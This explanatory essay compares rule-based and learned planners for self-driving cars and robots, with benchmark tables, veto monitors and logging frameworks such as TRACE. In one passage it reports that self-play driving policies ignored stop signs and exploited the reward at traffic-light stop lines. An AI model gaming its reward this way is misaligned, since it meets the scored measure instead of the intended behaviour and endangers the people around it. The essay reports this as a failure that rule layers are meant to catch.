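nuPlan is a benchmark made from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. A simulator recreates a recorded scene, and the planner under test drives one of the cars for 15 seconds. It receives the true positions of everything around it instead of camera images. In the non-reactive version of the test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the reactive version they respond to the planner's car. The score runs from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as a collision that is the planner's fault, can reduce the score for a scene to zero. Otherwise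 the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and similar measures. Researchers usually report results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes of 14 common types.

In 2023, rule-based planners were clearly ahead of learned ones on the nuPlan driving benchmark. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner that combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to produce 15 options. It simulates each option on the assumption that other cars keep their speed and direction, then scores the results and drives the best one. PDM-Closed scored between 92 and 93 in both versions of the test, while an older planner that had learned from human drivers scored under 70. A close variant with a learned component came first of 25 teams in that year's nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning*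 (2024), which presents the benchmark, describes the best entry in the closed-loop tests as mostly rule-based. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) later reproduced PDM-Closed's scores to within 0.01 points.

Learned planners have since caught up. *DriveZero* (2026) describes DriveRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation without imitating human drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a planner that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself. The table compares them with PDM-Closed, with a planner trained on human driving, and with two designs that add rules to learned planning. It includes results from Test14-hard, a harder set of scenes, and from interPlan, which adds crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers.

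| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | interPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned from people | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | mixed | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 | not reported |
| Mosaic | mixed | 95.6 | 94.2 | not reported | 54 |
| TerraZero | learned by trial and error | not reported | 94.2 | not reported | 71 |
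| DriveRL | learned by trial and error | 95.2 | 94.3 | 89.2 | not reported |

On ordinary scenes, the rules now lower scores by about two points. The order of the top three means little, because they are within 0.1 points of each other with reactive traffic and their developers reported the scores themselves. Published tables also disagree by more than this 0.1-point gap. For *CaRL* (2025), another planner trained by trial and error, *DriveZero* lists 93.1 with reactive traffic and *TerraZero* lists 90.6.

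The gap looks much wider on Test14-hard, but *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the set consists of the scenes on which PDM-Closed did worst. interPlan is a fairer test of unusual situations, and TerraZero leads there by 29 points, although its developers had trained it on the same kinds of construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. Better rules reduce that lead to about 7 points. *TerraZero* reports that SPDM, a rule-based relative of PDM-Closed, reaches 63.7 on interPlan when it considers 60 options instead of 15. The paper calls this a trade-off because SPDM then does worse on Val14, but only by 0.7 points.

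Even a hand-written planner can be hard to read. PDM-Closed adds up weighted scores. An early version of Bremner and colleagues' ethical robot did the same, and they abandoned that version partly because people found it hard to understand. DriveRL also has hand-written rules, which penalise bad events such as collisions and give scores for safety, compliance and comfort. These rules were used during training, so a log of the trained planner wouldn't show which of them had influenced a decision.

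### Planning with imperfect perception

A real car has to estimate the positions of other cars, and hand-written planners might cope badly with a perception network's mistakes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests this in a photorealistic simulator with UniAD, a learned driving model that detects objects and forecasts their movements before it plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners.

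Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100 and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for the learned planner. It gained nothing against cars that steered toward it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. The result shows that rules can beat one learned planner using that planner's own perception. It does not show that they can beat the best learned planners, since a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

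The substitution also helps locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and he couldn't tell whether perception or planning was to blame.

### Folding laundry

For some tasks, such as folding a pile of mixed clothes, nobody seems to have written adequate rules. In 2010, Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Berkeley programmed a robot to fold towels by finding their corners. It succeeded with all 50 towels in their test but took more than 20 minutes per towel. The method relied on every item being a rectangle.

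A crumpled shirt has no such convenient description. A guard needs a belief to test, such as "the left sleeve is under the collar", but a shirt can lie in countless ways, with most of it hidden from the camera. The result of a pull also depends on the fabric and on where it sticks to itself. In 2024 Physical Intelligence showed π0, its vision-language-action model, taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. The company had recorded people doing the task by remote control, so it did not have to describe the state of a shirt in words.

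People can still write rules for such a robot, for example that the arm must stop if a hand comes within its reach. A rule like this forbids some movements and leaves the folding to the network.

### A rule layer that can veto

Learned driving policies sometimes break rules that are easy to write down. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports policies that ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. An engineer could add a rule layer that checks each command before it reaches the motors.

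The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complicated controller with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the complicated controller control the system only while the backup could still take over safely. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on the proven control laws of the 747.

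Suppose a learned policy sets the warehouse robot's speed, and the company wants the robot to have stopped by the time anyone is within 0.5 m. The robot can brake at 1.5 m/s², needs 0.1 s to react, and may meet someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. At a speed of v, the distance to the nearest person must then be at least

0.5 + 0.1v + v²/3 + 1.5(0.1 + v/1.5)

The second and third terms are how far the robot travels before it stops, and the last is how far the person walks in that time. At 0.9 m/s the robot needs 1.91 m, and at 0.3 m/s it needs 1.01 m. If the policy tries to speed up when somebody is 1.6 m away, the monitor writes this entry:

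| Field | Recorded value |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed command | speed up to 0.9 m/s (policy version 8.1) |
| Belief | nearest person 1.6 m (front camera) |
| Check | needs 1.91 m, so vetoed |
| Command issued | 0.3 m/s (backup rule R2, rule set 3.2) |

An engineer can trace the final command to the veto, the backup rule and the distance that triggered the veto, but not why the policy output a command to speed up. The calculation also shows that the five warehouse rules can't yet serve as the backup, because R2 would still let the robot drive at 0.3 m/s with somebody 0.9 m away, and that speed requires a distance of 1.01 m. The company would first have to raise R1's threshold to 1.01 m.

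A shield works in a similar way but takes into account more of what could happen later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a temporal logic specification and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. The shield either gives the learned policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice. It can block an action that is harmless in itself but leads to a situation with no safe way out. For example, if the specification forbids running out of charge in an aisle, the shield would stop the robot from entering a long aisle without enough charge to reach the far end. The log could record "enter aisle 7: blocked" and the specification that required the block. An engineer would also want an example of what the shield was preventing, since "blocked" alone doesn't show how entering the aisle would lead to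 a flat battery.

Suppose the monitor intervenes in 2% of cycles. In an eight-hour shift of 288,000 cycles, 5,760 entries would contain a veto and the other 282,240 would be marked "permitted". That may be enough for an inspector who wants to know whether the robot kept its distance, because every entry contains the distance and the result of the check. But a manager could not learn from the log why the robot stood beside a shelf for ten minutes. Standing still never breaks the distance rule, so all 6,000 entries from those ten minutes would be marked "permitted".

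The best evidence here that vetoes prevent collisions comes from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The system receives one proposal from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner, and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard. On Val14 with reactive traffic, the car caused 40 collisions without this check and 16 with it. *Mosaic* attributes ten of the 16 to faults in the benchmark that no planner could have avoided, and four to noisy perception and the assumption that other cars keep their speed and direction. A veto based on wrong information fails in the same way as any other rule, so this check would have missed the crouching worker if it had used the same detector.

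Mosaic rejected both proposals in only 0.12% of time steps. It isn't a full Simplex design, because its emergency stop doesn't have to pass the safety check. The stop brakes hard in a straight line, which is a sensible last resort but could still cause a collision with the car behind.

### Rules that choose among proposals

When more than one proposal passes the check, Mosaic scores each on three safety measures and a minimum for progress, all between 0 and 1, and multiplies these together. A zero on any of them eliminates the proposal's chances. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average in which time to collision counts for 7, progress for 5 and comfort for 2. If both proposals get full marks on the multiplied measures, the log entry might look like this:

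| | FlowDrive* | PDM-Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision check | passed | passed |
| Time to collision (3 s or more = 1) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Progress | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Comfort | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.93, selected |

An engineer can see that FlowDrive* lost because its path left only 2.1 seconds to a predicted collision. It would have won with more than about 2.6 seconds. But she can't see why FlowDrive* proposed that path, or why neither planner proposed a better one.

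Le Large and colleagues say that their design makes every decision "transparent and traceable". That is true of the choice between proposals, although a tie explains little. The two planners tied in 52.6% of time steps, and the logged reason for those selections would be that Mosaic chooses the learned planner by default.

Choosing by rule also performed worse in *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which compares a written scoring formula with a learned selector on the same learned proposals. The formula picked the best available proposal 68.9% of the time and the learned selector 86.6%. On Val14, the learned selector scored 1.2 points higher with non-reactive traffic and 2.9 higher with reactive traffic. It had more information, including the scene, so a better formula might recover some of the difference. Even with the learned selector, ExecDiffuser keeps a written check for leaving the road and for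 imminent collisions. When every proposal fails this check, it carries out a fixed safety manoeuvre and logs the failure.

Rules add less to performance as learned planners improve. According to *G2DP* (2026), the rule-based refinement in the earlier table added 12.8 points to Diffusion Planner on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, but only 4.1 points to a better learned planner. A company that adds rules mainly to raise its scores may eventually drop them, unless it also values the trace they provide.

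### Learned models that draft rules

A company can also use a learned model before the robot runs, to draft rules for people to approve. Suppose a language model reads reports of robots skidding and suggests R6: if the floor is wet, drive at 0.5 m/s. The record would have two parts:

| Record | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Approval, once | R6; drafted by a language model from 14 skid reports; model version and prompt; tests passed; engineer who approved it; rule set 3.3 |
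| Run time, every cycle | beliefs, including "floor wet"; guards; R6 selected; 0.5 m/s |

The engineer can trace each slowdown on a wet floor as fully as if a person had written R6. She can use the approval record to find the skid reports and someone who can answer for the rule, but not to learn why the model suggested 0.5 m/s. She can still check that figure by testing how well the robot brakes on a wet floor.

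She also has to check where the draft puts the rule. Adding "floor wet" doubles the 12 belief states to 24. If R6 is at the top of the list, it outranks R1 in the four states where the floor is wet and a person is nearer than 0.5 m, so the robot keeps driving at 0.5 m/s. Checking the 24 states would expose the mistake before anyone approved the draft. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that their nuclear rover's architecture could also work with learned plans, as long as both the decision-making agent and the program that explains it can access the plans.

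The traceability depends on the robot's software evaluating the approved rule as a guard. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models to write and amend "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). With the best generated constitution, judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases on their benchmark, and this constitution did better than those written by people. But a learned model also interprets these rules when it judges an action. The log could record that the model judged that an action broke rule 12, but not a condition that an engineer could recompute.

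### TRACE

Temel's framework, TRACE, keeps a fuller record around learned perception. Its four layers detect objects, form beliefs, choose an action and check how the robot carried it out. In one simulated warehouse scene, the robot stops when a worker is 1.5 m away, and the log records that distance and an estimated collision risk of 0.70 as the reasons. It also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away. Links connect the laser scan to the detection, then to the distance, the risk and the stop.

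Temel measures the quality of the log in three ways:

- **Evidence traceability** is the share of factors in a decision that a documented chain links to a sensor reading. TRACE scored 98.6%.
- **Temporal continuity** is the share of the period that the records cover. TRACE scored 99.0%.
- **Decision reconstructability** is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. TRACE scored 98.1%.

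The results come from 500 simulated decision cycles and largely reflect the failure rates Temel chose, such as a 3% chance of a corrupted evidence link and a 2% chance of a truncated rationale. The scores for SHAP and LIME are only estimates.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Temel reports that 23 of the 500 records could not be fully reconstructed, which would give a score of 95.4%, not 98.1%. One scenario scored 96.6% over 100 cycles, which is impossible if each cycle either passes or fails. Perhaps the program gave incomplete records partial credit, despite the definition. For continuity, four scenarios scored 100% and one scored 99%, which averages 99.8%, not 99.0%.

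A more basic limitation is that the three measures assess the log's completeness, not its accuracy. The warehouse entry that put the nearest person at 1.6 m, when a worker was crouching 0.4 m away, could have scored 100% on all of them. TRACE also requires the robot's software to expose its detected objects, beliefs and candidate actions. A policy that turns images directly into commands has none of these to expose, although Temel calls the framework "model-agnostic".

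### Storing the log

Temel estimates that TRACE produces 2 to 5 KB per decision. At ten decisions a second around the clock, that is 1.7 to 4.2 GB per robot per day. For 100,000 robots and the six months of log retention that the AI Act requires, Temel estimates a total of more than 30 petabytes (30 million GB). That total assumes 1.7 GB a day, and at 4.2 GB it would be about 76 petabytes. Temel projects that compression could reduce 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, but hasn't tested this at scale.

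For one robot working 250 eight-hour days, TRACE would produce roughly 140 to 350 GB, compared with 36 GB for the simpler warehouse log. Either amount would fit on an inexpensive drive.

Temel suggests saving space across a fleet by keeping every record in full for 24 hours, then keeping only the records the software has flagged and summaries of the rest. This could discard the evidence an investigator needs. The robot that never went to its charger applied its rules correctly in every cycle, so the software might have flagged nothing. If a worker reported an injury two days after a collision the robot hadn't detected, only the summary would be left. A company could reduce this risk by keeping full records for longer and letting workers flag incidents themselves.

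### What manufacturers say

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 suggest several developers keep separate checks beside their learned models, although they describe these only in outline. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a layer on the car that validates the paths its learned models generate. Such a layer may also contain learned parts, so it isn't necessarily a set of written rules. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said developers could connect them to conventional safety controllers, which handle tasks such as avoiding collisions and limiting contact forces.

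In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended end-to-end learning by arguing that some trade-offs are very hard to write in code, but a model can learn them from human driving. His example was a car that meets a large puddle and must either drive through it or briefly enter the oncoming lane. This is a good argument for letting a model propose the path, but the car could still have a written rule against entering the oncoming lane when another car is approaching.

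NVIDIA has described something close to the Simplex design. At the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would have both Alpamayo, NVIDIA's learned driving model, and a conventional system he called "fully traceable". A safety evaluator lets Alpamayo drive in situations where confidence is high and otherwise hands over to the conventional system. NVIDIA therefore has to maintain two complete driving systems, and Huang said the conventional one took years to build.
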